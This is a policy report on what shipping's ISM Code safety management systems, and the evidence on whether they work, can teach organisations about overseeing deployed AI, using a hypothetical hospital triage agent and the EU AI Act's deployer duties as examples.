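# Lessons from shipping safety management systems for the oversight of deployed AI

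## What the shipping code requires and what oversight of deployed AI means

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code is the worldwide standard for how shipping companies manage safety. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted it in 1993 and made it mandatory in stages from 1998. A company under the Code must run a safety management system (SMS), which is a documented set of responsibilities, procedures, reports and audits. Governments, or private bodies acting for them, inspect that system in the company's offices and on its ships.

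Hospitals, insurers and public offices now use AI systems that other firms built. Like shipping companies, they need to keep a complex and sometimes dangerous asset safe in daily use, long after the builder has handed it over. Shipping has 28 years of experience with safety management systems for this purpose. Nobody appears to have tested whether they work for AI, so any lesson from shipping remains an inference unless evidence about AI supports it.

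### How the Code came about

On 6 March 1987 the British car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. The sea flooded the decks and it capsized within minutes. The disaster killed 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch.

The assistant boatswain of the Herald of Free Enterprise was asleep in his cabin when he should have been closing the doors. But the official inquiry put more of the blame on his supervisors and the company's general culture, according to The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, held three crew members partly responsible, including the captain. He also found that a "disease of sloppiness" affected the management from top to bottom, the Los Angeles Times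 reported in *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*.

Turning that finding into a binding code took more than a decade. *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation* (Sharma, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from IMO's records. Britain told IMO within weeks that it had no evidence of a fundamental fault in the ship's design, but almost all of its first proposals were technical or operational. In November 1987, IMO's Assembly turned to management and asked for guidelines on how companies should run ferries, both on board and ashore. Britain then proposed requiring each ship to carry an operating manual and each company to name a person ashore to monitor safety. Other countries rejected both requirements, arguing that companies differed too widely and that each should choose its own arrangements. The guidelines IMO adopted in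 1989 were voluntary and included neither requirement, though Britain had already written both into its national law.

Opinion shifted after a second disaster, the 1990 fire on the ferry *Scandinavian Star*. Norway's commission of inquiry recommended making the guidelines compulsory and having governments verify compliance. Its report quoted British officials who felt that other countries had treated the lessons of the *Herald* as a British matter only. The Nordic countries drafted mandatory rules, borrowing independent audits and management reviews from the ISO 9000 quality standards. IMO had twice rejected the proposal for a person ashore, but now accepted it quickly. Sharma concludes that the *Scandinavian Star* did more than the *Herald* to shape the final rules. The order of events supports this, although the records cannot show whether the British proposals would eventually have succeeded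 without a second disaster.

Japan and Greece still objected that the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, dealt with ships and not with private companies. Greece also doubted that a government could certify a company based in another country. Despite these objections, a conference in May 1994 added a new chapter to SOLAS that made the Code binding. The requirement took effect for certain types of ship on 1 July 1998 and for most other cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on 1 July 2002.

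### What the Code asks of a company

In the Code, "company" means the shipowner or the manager that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. Part A sets out the company's duties in twelve sections. The table summarizes the text of those sections, which IMO adopted and later amended.

| Section of Part A | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 1. General | Run an SMS that covers policy, instructions, lines of authority, reporting, emergencies and audits; assess all identified risks |
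| 2. Policy | Write a safety and environmental policy and apply it at every level, afloat and ashore |
| 3. Responsibilities | Define in writing who manages, performs and checks safety work |
| 4. Designated person | Appoint someone ashore who monitors safety and has direct access to top management |
| 5. Master | State clearly that the ship's captain has overriding authority on safety and pollution |
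| 6. Personnel | Crew each ship adequately with qualified and medically fit seafarers; brief and train them |
| 7. Operations | Write procedures, plans and instructions for key shipboard operations |
| 8. Emergencies | Identify likely emergencies, plan for them and hold drills |
| 9. Reports | Have crews report accidents, hazards and breaches of the rules; investigate and correct |
| 10. Maintenance | Inspect the ship; identify and test equipment whose sudden failure would be dangerous |
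| 11. Documents | Keep valid documents where people need them and remove obsolete ones |
| 12. Verification | Audit the SMS internally at least every twelve months and evaluate it periodically |

Most of these requirements set a goal and leave the method open. Section 7, for instance, does not list the key operations or prescribe what a procedure should contain. The code is written this way because, according to its preamble, no two shipping companies are the same and ships operate under very different conditions. A company that runs chemical tankers and one that runs island ferries would need different manuals.

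IMO's *2023 Guidelines on Implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* add a second reason. If governments assess companies against detailed prescriptions, companies may adopt other people's solutions and then struggle to develop ones that suit their own ships. The guidelines therefore advise governments to judge whether a system meets its objectives, and to add few criteria of their own.

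That advice is hard to follow. The same guidelines state that an auditor can judge whether an SMS achieves the Code's general safety objectives only by checking that it complies with the Code's requirements. A certificate therefore gives evidence that a company has the required system and uses it, but doesn't measure how safe its ships are. This distinction matters for anyone who wants to certify AI management in the same way.

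The Code sets a few exact requirements. Every company's designated person must have direct access to the highest level of management. Companies must carry out internal audits every twelve months, with an extension of up to three months allowed in exceptional circumstances.

### One ship's path through the system

Suppose a Greek owner registers a bulk carrier in Liberia and hires a firm in Singapore to operate it. The Singapore firm becomes the "company" because it takes over the duties under the Code. Liberia is the flag State, the country that must enforce the Code on the ship. The owner must tell the Liberian authorities who the company is.

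Most flag States delegate at least some company audits to recognized organizations (ROs), usually classification societies, the private bodies that also survey hulls and machinery. The RO's auditors start at the office in Singapore. They want objective evidence that the SMS has been running for at least three months, both ashore and on at least one ship of each type the company operates. They also check the records of the company's internal audit.

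If the auditors are satisfied, the company receives a Document of Compliance (DOC). It lasts up to five years and covers only the ship types named on it, so a company certified for bulk carriers needs a further check before it can operate tankers. The company needs an audit every year to keep the document valid.

Next, auditors board the ship to check whether the captain and crew follow the approved system. If they do, the ship receives a Safety Management Certificate (SMC), which also lasts up to five years, with at least one check in between. New companies and newly acquired ships can start on interim certificates.

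A ship's SMC depends on its company's DOC. An auditor records a non-conformity when a company or ship does not meet a requirement. The non-conformity is major if it seriously threatens people, the ship or the environment, or if the Code is not being implemented effectively and systematically. If there is evidence of major non-conformities in the company, the flag State should withdraw the DOC, and every SMC that depends on it is then withdrawn too. A failure in the Singapore office can therefore stop all the company's ships under that flag from operating.

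When the bulk carrier calls at Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors may board it under port State control, the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they visit. The inspectors can issue deficiency notices or detain the ship. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024) describes port State control as the last line of defence and as a snapshot, less systematic and less detailed than a flag State's inspection should be.

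Real fleets are often more complicated than this one. When a company's ships fly several flags, each flag State issues its own DOC for the ships under its flag. MCA's *Annex B*, draft guidance from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, calls for such a company to agree a single audit plan with all its flag States before any audit. Under the 2023 guidelines, verification does not relieve the company or the captain of their own duties.

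### The revision under way

The Code is now under a long review. Norway proposed a comprehensive review, and IMO's Maritime Safety Committee put the proposal on hold until a panel of experts had finished the 2024 study. The panel recommended changing both the Code and the guidelines on implementing it. For example, it wanted a new requirement on management of change, which means formally checking the risks of a change before making it. It also wanted a definition of "company" that fits modern networks of contractors.

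The committee chose the narrower option at its session of 18–27 June 2025. It agreed to revise the guidelines for governments and companies but left the Code unchanged, according to IMO's *MSC 110th session*. According to *Proposals to improve the implementation of the ISM Code by Administrations* (2026), by the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), this was because the discussions identified implementation as a key challenge, while the Code itself was widely seen as fit for purpose. ICS represents shipowners, who have an obvious interest in avoiding new obligations. It has also proposed wording to keep auditors from imposing requirements beyond the Code's text.

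Work on the guidelines began at a sub-committee meeting on 20–24 July 2026. According to ABS's *Brief* (2026), from an American classification society, the scope includes safety culture, fatigue, management of change and digital safety management systems, and completion is planned for 2028. According to *IMO III 12* (2026), from the Norwegian classification society DNV, the sub-committee will also examine the implications for the guidelines of the 2024 accident in which the container ship *Dali* brought down a bridge in Baltimore. IMO only urges governments to follow these guidelines, so the revision will change the advice on the Code but not its binding text.

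### Providers, deployers and a hospital

European law distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls them developers and users, with the caveat that "user" means the organisation and not the person at the keyboard.

A hypothetical public hospital buys an AI agent for its emergency department. An agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks and operates other software to do so, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The hospital's agent reads the notes and vital signs of arriving patients, proposes how urgently a doctor should see each of them, orders routine tests and updates the waiting list. A nurse can overrule it. Its provider built it on another developer's general-purpose model and releases updates several times a year.

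The hospital is the deployer, and its position is like that of the company in the ISM Code. It did not build the agent, but it decides where the agent works, who watches it and what happens when it goes wrong. Oversight of deployed AI means that, for as long as the agent is in use, somebody has to answer for it, notice when it ranks a heart attack as indigestion, collect the nurses' complaints, check each update, and switch it off if necessary. The provider's tests before the sale can inform this work but cannot replace it, because they were not done in this department with its patients and staff.

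### What the law asks of deployers

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act lists duties for organisations that, like the hospital, deploy "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for emergency patient triage. This year's amendments did not change the article's wording, as shown by the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

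Under Article 26, the hospital would have to use the agent according to the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to monitor the agent and, to the extent that it controls the input data, ensure the data are relevant and representative. If the hospital had reason to think the agent posed a risk even when staff followed the instructions, it would have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It would have to report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. The hospital would also have to keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, tell staff about the agent before introducing it, and tell patients that it helps make decisions about them. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess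 the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

Article 26 has provisions similar to the sections on personnel, reports and documents in Part A of the ISM Code. It has no equivalent of the designated person's direct access to top management, and it does not require deployers to audit their own arrangements. A hospital could therefore comply with Article 26 without making anyone responsible for checking whether its oversight works.

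None of this binds the hospital yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Duties on deployers under the AI Act | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025, in softer terms since July 2026 |
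| Avoid prohibited uses | 2 February 2025, with further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 26 and 27 for listed high-risk uses, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

So in December 2026 the Act requires the hospital to support its staff's understanding of AI, avoid banned uses and disclose certain others. It does not yet require the hospital to oversee the agent in operation. Data-protection and medical law still apply, and Article 26 will later apply in addition to them.

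The delay may last longer for systems already in use. The high-risk rules will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The rule is hard to apply to an agent that changes with every update, because someone must decide when a series of small updates amounts to a significant change.

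A deployer can also unintentionally become a provider. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital had bought a general office assistant and used it to rank emergency patients, it would have taken on the provider's much heavier obligations. The original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

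The hospital's duties are separate from those of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose models, and other laws on incident reports and audits apply directly to large developers. A developer's compliance with these laws does not prove that the hospital's emergency department uses the agent safely.

Frontier developers are often deployers too, because their staff use the company's models for daily work. Article 26 would cover little of that use because it applies only to high-risk systems, and writing software and running experiments are not on the list of high-risk uses. Where the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, has exclusive charge of a provider's system, the 2026 amendments also put deployers in the same corporate group under its supervision. The amendments do not add a duty for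 those deployers to oversee the models they use in-house.

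## Judging whether a safety management system works

An organisation considering shipping's approach will want to know whether it prevents enough harm to justify the effort. A certificate cannot show this, because it does not measure safety. Comparing the amount of harm in similar organisations with and without the system would give stronger evidence. Ideally, a lottery would decide which organisations adopt it first, because companies that volunteer are often already careful, and their good records may owe little to the system.

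Shipping never ran such a test, although it nearly had what it needed for one. The Code took effect in two stages, so for four years tankers that had to comply sailed alongside container ships that did not have to. But IMO's Maritime Safety Committee did not agree on an evaluation until May 2002, about six weeks before the second stage began.

### The casualty figures

The long-run figures come from the insurer Allianz, and IMO's 2024 study reproduces them. Thirty years ago the world fleet lost about 200 ships of over 100 gross tonnage a year. In 2023 it lost 26, a record low. But reported serious casualties, which include fires, collisions, groundings and machinery breakdowns, rose by 6%, from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023.

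Neither the loss figures a supporter of the Code might cite nor the casualty figures a critic might cite isolate its effect. Loss figures from two years, three decades apart, do not show whether losses were already falling before 1998 or fell faster afterwards. Over the same decades, owners also replaced old ships, governments introduced a global distress and safety system, and port States set up regional inspection schemes. Lappalainen, Kuronen and Tapaninen concluded in *Evaluation of the Ism Code in the Finnish Shipping Companies* that nobody could precisely separate the Code's effect from, for example, that of newer ships.

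The casualty count has a different problem in that it isn't adjusted for the number of ships. Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo (2023), in *A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness*, put the growth of the world merchant fleet at 63% over two decades. If the fleet grew by more than 6% between 2014 and 2023, casualties per ship fell. They also cite figures from the data firm Lloyd's List Intelligence that do adjust for fleet size, which show that casualties per ship barely changed between 2012 and 2020, while losses fell by 56%. One possible reason is that stronger ships survive fires that would once have sunk them, and so are counted as casualties instead of losses. That would be a real gain, but much of it would be due to better shipbuilding.

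Procedures and training should affect some injuries more directly. Data from InterManager, the ship managers' association, cover trips and falls, enclosed spaces and lifeboats. IMO's panel saw no noticeable decrease in these kinds of crew deaths and accidents between 2013 and 2023.

### The 2005 assessment

IMO's *Assessment of the impact and effectiveness of implementation of the ISM Code* (2005) was the evaluation the committee had asked for. A group of independent experts from governments, universities and the industry wrote it, with a chairman from ICS, the shipowners' association. They considered using "hard data" such as detention records, but saw no way to separate the Code's effects from those of other rules of the same period. They decided to collect opinions instead, using four questionnaires, one each for crews, office staff, companies and governments.

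The overwhelming majority of replies supported the Code, which surprised the experts because it did not match their own experience. They concluded that people who had benefited from the Code were the keenest to reply, so the answers did not represent the industry. They wrote that hearing from the others would require funding for researchers to go into the field.

The group still reported "tangible positive benefits" where companies embraced the Code as a step towards a safety culture. That is close to circular, since companies with this attitude might have done well under any scheme. A hospital that emailed its nurses a questionnaire about a new way of overseeing AI would run the same risk, because it might hear mostly from nurses who found the new method useful and not from those who ignored it.

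### Accidents before and after the Code

Tzannatos and Kokotos (2009), in *Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period*, examined 268 accidents to Greek-flagged ships between 1993 and 2006. Official investigations found a person ultimately responsible for 63.9% of the accidents before the Code and 51.7% of those after it. The difference narrowly meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.045).

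However, this is a share of accidents, not a rate per ship. It would fall if crews made fewer mistakes, but also if engines failed more often. As a rough check, the published percentages imply 76 human-caused accidents before the Code and 77 after it, while accidents with other causes rose from 43 to 72. If the periods divide at July 1998, the first lasted about five and a half years and the second about eight and a half. Human-caused accidents then fell from about 14 to 9 a year, and the others rose slightly, from about 8 to 8.5. So the lower share seems to reflect fewer human-caused accidents a year. Calculating the risk per ship would require the size of the Greek fleet in each year.

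Almost all of the improvement was in tankers and in ferries that carry vehicles, where the human-caused share fell from 84.0% to 54.8%. For all other ships it barely changed, from 49.3% to 48.7%. This weakens the case that the Code caused the improvement, because bulk carriers, the largest group among the other ships, came under the Code on the same day as tankers.

Knapp and Franses (2009), in *Does ratification matter and do major conventions improve safety and decrease pollution*, used a much larger sample of 50,367 casualties worldwide, in monthly totals from 1977 to 2007. They used regression to estimate the Code's effect while holding other factors constant, including the age and size of the ships, the season, freight earnings, detentions and the start dates of other conventions. The Code's entry into force was associated with fewer casualties at all three levels of seriousness.

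Knapp and Franses found the improvement in bulk carriers and general cargo ships, with weaker statistical support, and not in tankers or passenger ships. The Greek study gives the opposite answer about which ships the Code made safer, though the two results are not strictly comparable, since one concerns the causes of accidents and the other their number. New rules on life-saving equipment and fire tests also took effect on the same day as the Code in July 1998, and their effects are hard to separate from the Code's using monthly totals. Serious casualties were already lower between the Code's adoption and its start. Companies may have prepared early, or something else may have been improving safety in the 1990s.

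Mok and colleagues asked whether the Code keeps working. They divided Korean accident records from 1989 to 2020 into four eight-year periods, the first of which preceded the Code. The merchant fleet averaged 143 accidents a year in the first period, then 133, 124 and 127. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The Korean study also had a comparison group, which the Greek study lacked. Korean fishing boats are outside the Code but sail in the same waters as the merchant ships and report to the same authority. The trend in the merchant ships' record was significantly better than the trend for the fishing boats, which suggests that the Code helps. But it was significantly worse than the trend for the world merchant fleet, which is also under the Code. Both comparisons are imperfect, because fishing is a different business with its own economic troubles and the world figures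 come from a database with uneven reporting. The severity of accidents matters as well, because a total that combines serious and less serious accidents can hide an improvement in the serious ones. Less serious accidents to Korean merchant ships rose by 58% between the last two periods, from 665 to 1,051, while serious ones declined.

A survey of attitudes gives the Code partial support. *A study on the effectiveness of the ISM Code* (Jung, 2017) compared the answers of 208 Korean seafarers, some on ocean-going ships under the Code and some on domestic ships outside it. Those under the Code rated their companies higher on commitment to safety, management involvement, reporting, learning and rewards. The two groups did not differ significantly on communication or on the power of employees to influence safety. But ocean-going and domestic ships differ in many ways besides the Code, and better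 attitudes do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

### Evidence from other industries

Factories, chemical plants and airlines also run safety management systems, and might have produced better evidence than shipping has. Thomas (2012) searched seven databases for *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, written for Australia's transport accident investigators. Of 2,009 articles, 37 measured effects on safety in a usable way. Most of the 37 concerned injuries at work. Only 14 dealt with systems meant to prevent rare disasters, and only two of those came from shipping.

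The 37 studies were of low quality. In 18 of them, the only measure of safety was what people said about it, often in the same questionnaire that asked about the system. Someone who is content with an employer may rate both the system and safety highly, which produces a correlation even if the system does nothing. Thomas found only one randomised trial, and it did not measure whether safety improved.

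Several of the studies with objective measures found fewer accidents in companies with certified systems. Thomas concluded that such systems appear to reduce accidents, especially where an organisation puts real effort into them. The studies disagreed about which parts of a system matter. In Thai construction, accident investigation, audits, control of subcontractors and safety incentives were associated with fewer accidents. In American manufacturing, the important parts were identifying hazards, tracking the measures against them and promoting health. Thomas suggested that effort across the whole system may matter more than any single part. An earlier review by IWH, a Canadian research institute, *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management systems*, had found the evidence insufficient in 2005.

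Two studies in Thomas's review are particularly relevant to anyone who plans to rely on audits or incident counts. European researchers scored hazardous industrial sites with a standard audit tool and found that the scores predicted neither injuries nor leaks. An American team compared companies' everyday injury records with their records of major accidents and found no real relationship, so a company with few minor injuries can still be at risk of a major accident.

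One can argue for adopting these systems without strong proof that they work. Thomas recalls the old remark that nobody has ever run a randomised trial of the parachute. Some precautions follow from logic, because an organisation has to find out why an accident happened to stop it from happening again. This is a fair defence of investigating accidents, but a much weaker one of a complete system with a dozen parts, each of which takes time from the others. Thomas also warns that a growing list of safety activities may spread a limited budget too thinly.

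IMO's 2024 study cites a survey of 163 shipping companies in Greece. Companies that also held a certificate for the ISO 9001 quality standard did better on measures of the Code's effectiveness. Continuous improvement, which means regularly correcting and refining the system, was associated with better performance. But every company in the sample was subject to the Code, so the survey cannot show what the Code itself achieved. ISO certification is also voluntary, and better-run companies may be more likely to seek it.

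### Testing the 2024 study

Earlier research was mostly inconclusive. The 2024 study, by four experts, combined a literature review with five kinds of data.

| Source | What the panel collected |
|---|---|
| Interviews | 30, after 51 invitations, with governments, companies, inspectors, seafarers' organisations and others |
| Online survey | 1,501 working seafarers, of whom 273 answered an open question about the Code |
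| Accident investigations | 65 reports on accidents since 2010 |
| Audit records | Findings from 2019 to 2023, from six recognized organizations and one flag State |
| Port inspections | Records from 2013 to 2023 of the Tokyo MoU, an agreement among 22 port authorities in the Asia-Pacific region |

The safety management system contributed to the accident in 53 of the 65 cases, or 82%. The panel found its reports by searching IMO's casualty database for the phrases "International Safety Management" and "Safety Management System", and added three more later. An investigator who saw nothing wrong with a company's system might never have used those words, and the search would then have missed the report. The 82% therefore describes accidents in which safety management had already come up, not accidents in general.

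Even a true base rate would not show whether gaps in safety management systems cause accidents. If most ships have gaps in their systems, then most ships that have accidents will have them too, whether or not the gaps contributed. To find out, the panel would have needed to look for the same gaps on ships that had no accident.

A figure of 94% needs even more caution. It appears to come from adding two rows of the panel's results: 31 reports in which the company had not fully implemented its system, and 30 in which the system was lacking at the organisational level. Together these make 61 of 65 reports, but a report can appear in both rows. The seven rows add up to 124, almost twice the number of reports, so many reports must appear more than once. The share with at least one of the two faults could therefore be well below 94%.

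The survey's wording biases it in the same direction. Seafarers could name "any specific areas of the ISM Code" they thought needed improvement or revision. Almost any answer to that question is a criticism, and 273 seafarers, 18% of those who took part, gave one. Their complaints, many about paperwork, show what bothers seafarers but not how many are bothered. Almost all of the 273 were officers, and a third were captains. The survey provides very little information about ordinary crew members, who have to follow the procedures that officers supervise.

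Audit results vary widely between recognized organizations. At one, about 9% of audits led to a non-conformity, at another 45–50%, and at most of the rest 20–30%. Perhaps the first one certifies better companies, or perhaps its auditors are more lenient. The data don't show which. Port inspection records are just as ambiguous. The number of inspections that found faults in safety management fell from 2,329 in 2013 to 1,190 in 2023, but the share of those ships that inspectors detained rose from 24.8% to 37.6%. Safety management may have improved on all but the worst ships, or inspectors may have stopped recording minor faults as safety management faults.

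The panel responds to such doubts with triangulation, since any one source may mislead but a conclusion is stronger when several agree. Triangulation works best when the sources have different biases. Here the accident reports, survey answers and audit findings all select for faults, so they would all show faults in any case. The interviews are a better check because they began with an open question about benefits as well as problems. Most of the groups interviewed credited the Code with higher safety standards, and most said it had made companies accountable. The interviewees mostly worked with the Code for a living, but they also described many defects, which they had no evident reason to invent.

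The study is therefore good evidence of how safety management systems go wrong, which is what the later sections use it for, but weak evidence of how often they do. It also does not measure how many accidents the Code has prevented.

### How a deployer could measure its own system

A hospital that adopts similar arrangements for its triage agent can avoid several of these problems by planning the measurement in advance. The method below is an inference from shipping's difficulties and ordinary statistics.

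The hospital needs to measure harm for some months before anything changes, so that it has a baseline. Lappalainen and colleagues found that few Finnish shipping companies had a numerical measure of safety. When asked how safe their ships were, managers relied on a general impression of how they compared with other companies. The hospital could count how many patients per 10,000 arrivals the agent ranked as less urgent than they were. It should write down the definition of this error in advance, so that nobody can later narrow it to make the result look better.

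If several hospitals use the agent, they can adopt the new safety arrangements at different times, in random order. Suppose four emergency departments start in January, April, July and October. A flu wave or an update from the provider would affect all four at about the same time, but only some would have the new arrangements. Comparing those departments with the ones still waiting is therefore fairer than a simple before-and-after comparison. The waiting departments must keep their existing safeguards, and if anyone discovers a dangerous fault, all four must fix it immediately.

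Completed checklists, training records and passed audits should be recorded separately from harm to patients. One audit tool failed to predict leaks, which is a reason not to treat these records as a substitute for counting harm.

Small numbers are the next difficulty. Suppose the baseline suggests 10 serious incidents a year, and in the first year of the new system there are 6. That looks like a 40% improvement. But if incidents occur independently at a steady average rate, their yearly number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. With an average of 10, the probability of seeing 6 or fewer is

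P(X ≤ 6) = e⁻¹⁰ × (10⁰/0! + 10¹/1! + … + 10⁶/6!) ≈ 0.13.

So even if the new system did nothing, a year this good or better would happen about 13% of the time. If the 10 is the count from a single year, that year may have been unlucky, and the chance of a drop at least this large rises to about 23%. More data help a great deal. If three similar hospitals expected 30 incidents between them and had 18, the improvement would still be 40%, but chance alone would produce a drop at least that large only about 1% of the time.

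The count also depends on what staff report. Suppose 20 incidents happened in the year before the new system, and staff reported half of them. The system cuts incidents to 14 and encourages staff to speak up, so they now report 80%. The hospital would see reports rise from 10 to 11 and might conclude that its patients were less safe. To guard against this, a doctor could review a random sample of cases every month, whether or not anyone had complained, without being told which departments had the new system.

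Even this would mostly capture frequent, moderate errors. The American comparison of injuries and major accidents suggests that a good yearly count gives little reassurance about rare catastrophes, such as an update that misranks every stroke patient for a night. The hospital would have to test for such failures directly, for instance by running invented stroke cases through a copy of the agent after each update and timing how long staff take to notice a fault and switch the agent off.

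## Deciding who is answerable and who may stop the system

Someone must have the authority to switch off a faulty triage agent in the middle of the night, and someone must have the money, staff and records to keep it safe throughout the year. In shipping, the ISM Code divides these jobs between two parties. The company is responsible for safety as a whole, while the master, the ship's captain, has final authority on board.

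### How an owner can hand over responsibility and keep the budget

When a manager or a bareboat charterer, who rents a ship without a crew, takes over the ship's operation and all the duties under the Code, the section on company responsibilities in IMO's text requires the owner only to report who that company is. The company, not the owner, must provide the resources and support for its designated person ashore.

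The Code's definition of "company" doesn't require an owner who hands over responsibility for a ship to hand over the budget too. On the bulk carrier with a Greek owner and a manager in Singapore, the manager is answerable for a worn-out lifeboat winch, but the owner may have to approve the cost of a new one. One seafarer described this problem in the survey for IMO's 2024 study, saying that the manager holds the certificate and the owner controls the budget while the ship waits for spare parts. A port State control official told the panel that what gets done depends on the fee in the management contract, "not what's actually the safest".

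The manager may then hire one firm to recruit the crew, another to maintain the ship and a third to carry out internal audits. A seafarers' representative described ships whose crews came from five agencies in five countries. Many of these sailors leave after four to eight months, which the port official thought was too short a time to learn a safety management system. A flag State official said that when other firms handle crewing and technical work, the company's safety manager may have no access to the technical files or crew documents, which makes audits very hard to finish.

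Section 12 of the Code requires the company to check periodically that everyone doing delegated safety work, including subcontractors, is acting in line with the company's responsibilities. But a recognized organization told the panel that ship operators often lack the resources or expertise to do this.

### Whether company structure matters

Half of the groups the panel interviewed thought company structure made the Code less effective. Most said the Code was not designed for today's companies, which may spread their work over several countries or have no real head office. Auditors have little guidance on which activities must take place at the company's registered address, so each recognized organization decides for itself.

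Other groups said structure made no difference, because the company's senior managers remain responsible however they divide the work. One group argued that a manager has a duty to make sure its contracts with owners and charterers allow safe operation.

Both views can be right, because one concerns legal responsibility and the other practical power. The Singapore firm can be fully responsible for the winch and still be unable to buy one. It could refuse a contract that leaves too little for repairs, but might then lose the business to a less careful competitor.

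The panel's evidence on this point is mostly opinion. A better test would compare accident rates on similar ships, some run by their owners and others by hired managers. Hired managers might even do better, since a specialist firm with 200 ships may know more about safety than an owner with two.

### Proposals for owners and top managers

The panel wanted the Code to state that a company keeps ultimate responsibility for any work it delegates. Subcontractors would have to give access to all their relevant systems and documents, and companies would have to verify the agencies that supply their crews. An owner who hires a manager would have to provide enough resources to run the ship safely and name a contact for the manager's designated person. The duty to provide resources would probably make the most difference, because it falls on the party that has the money.

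The panel also wanted clearer duties for top managers. The Code calls commitment from the top the "cornerstone of good safety management", but only in its preamble, which places no specific duty on anyone. The panel proposed moving that statement into the Code's binding part and reported strong support for spelling out what chief executives and other senior managers must do. One company representative wanted investigators to question the chief executive after accidents such as the wreck of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*.

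Another company representative feared that reopening the Code would tempt governments to fill it with detailed rules. That worry is reasonable for procedures and risk assessments but weaker for naming who is answerable, because a company can do that and still choose its own methods. A more serious objection is that a chief executive can sign a safety policy and never look at it again. The duty would need to include something others can check, such as approving the safety budget each year.

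With the Code itself left unchanged, these proposals can enter only the revised guidelines, as advice.

### The master's overriding authority

Section 5 of the Code requires the company to state in its safety management system that the ship's master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" about safety and pollution, and may ask the company for help. The company must also define the master's duties in writing, including giving clear orders, checking that the crew meets the requirements, and reporting faults in the system to the office. Section 6 requires the company to give the master the support needed to do the job safely.

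If a customer expects the bulk carrier in Rotterdam on Friday and a storm lies ahead, the master may slow down or take a longer route. The office cannot lawfully write a procedure that removes this choice. It can still call to ask why the ship is late, and decide whether to offer the master another contract.

Researchers at Cardiff University studied how often this kind of pressure matters. They made nine voyages, interviewed 400 seafarers and collected about 2,500 questionnaires from five countries. Linington (2019) reported the results in *Mutual disrespect*, an article on a maritime unions' website. Almost a third of respondents said that shore staff had prevented them from acting in the best interests of the crew, and 18% said the same about the interests of the ship. In one case, managers resisted a master's request to change course to avoid a typhoon.

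These figures show that such conflicts are common, but not how dangerous they are. Refusing a request for better food and refusing a change of course could both count as acting against the crew's interests. The office may also have been right in some cases, since it can have weather data or technical advice that the ship lacks.

Another Cardiff study, *'Between a rock and a hard place'* (Sampson, Turgo and colleagues, 2019), looked at how officers make decisions under this pressure. It drew on 303 interviews in which navigating officers and engineers on cargo ships responded to vignettes, which are short descriptions of realistic situations. The study found that distrust and fear affected officers' decisions and produced "a degree of organisational paralysis". Vignettes let researchers put the same problem to many people, but officers may not act at sea as they say they would in an interview.

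According to Linington, this is how officers caught in such conflicts protected themselves: some followed an instruction they thought unsafe but demanded it in writing, some waited for the office to decide, and others acted without approval and accepted the consequences. Waiting is especially worrying in an emergency, because the Code gives the master authority so that the ship does not have to wait.

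Smaller studies suggest the same. For *Navigating Organisational Control*, a student thesis, Karlsson (2025) interviewed eight captains and chief officers on Scandinavian-flagged cargo ships. Customers' demands and economic pressure led to more procedures and left the officers less room for their own judgement. In the 2024 study, seven seafarers raised problems with the master's authority, and one wrote that it existed "only on paper". But a few of the groups interviewed found the rule clear, and one seafarers' representative thought some people believed they had more authority than the Code gives them.

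### Why audits rarely find the problem

In audits, by contrast, few non-conformities concern the master's responsibility and authority. In the records that IMO's panel obtained from recognized organizations, this category accounted for 2.2% of non-conformities in company audits and 2.3% in ship audits. One flag State's figures were lower, at 1.1% and 1.5%. In port inspections in the Asia-Pacific region, this category accounted for 1.9% of safety management deficiencies, compared with 22.9% for maintenance.

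The panel thought it more likely that audits and inspections have trouble detecting when companies undermine their masters than that companies rarely do so, and the Cardiff results support that view. An auditor can easily check that the manual contains the required statement, but a phone call pressing a master to meet a deadline leaves little trace. A master who gave in also has little reason to mention it in front of the company's managers.

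The panel proposed stronger protection for masters, a right to report breaches of the Code directly to the flag State or port State, and a complaint procedure modelled on the one seafarers already have under the Maritime Labour Convention. Direct reporting would help most with repeated pressure, because a port State can detain a ship whose owner refuses to repair it. It would help less when a master has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to a typhoon. Masters also might not use the right if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

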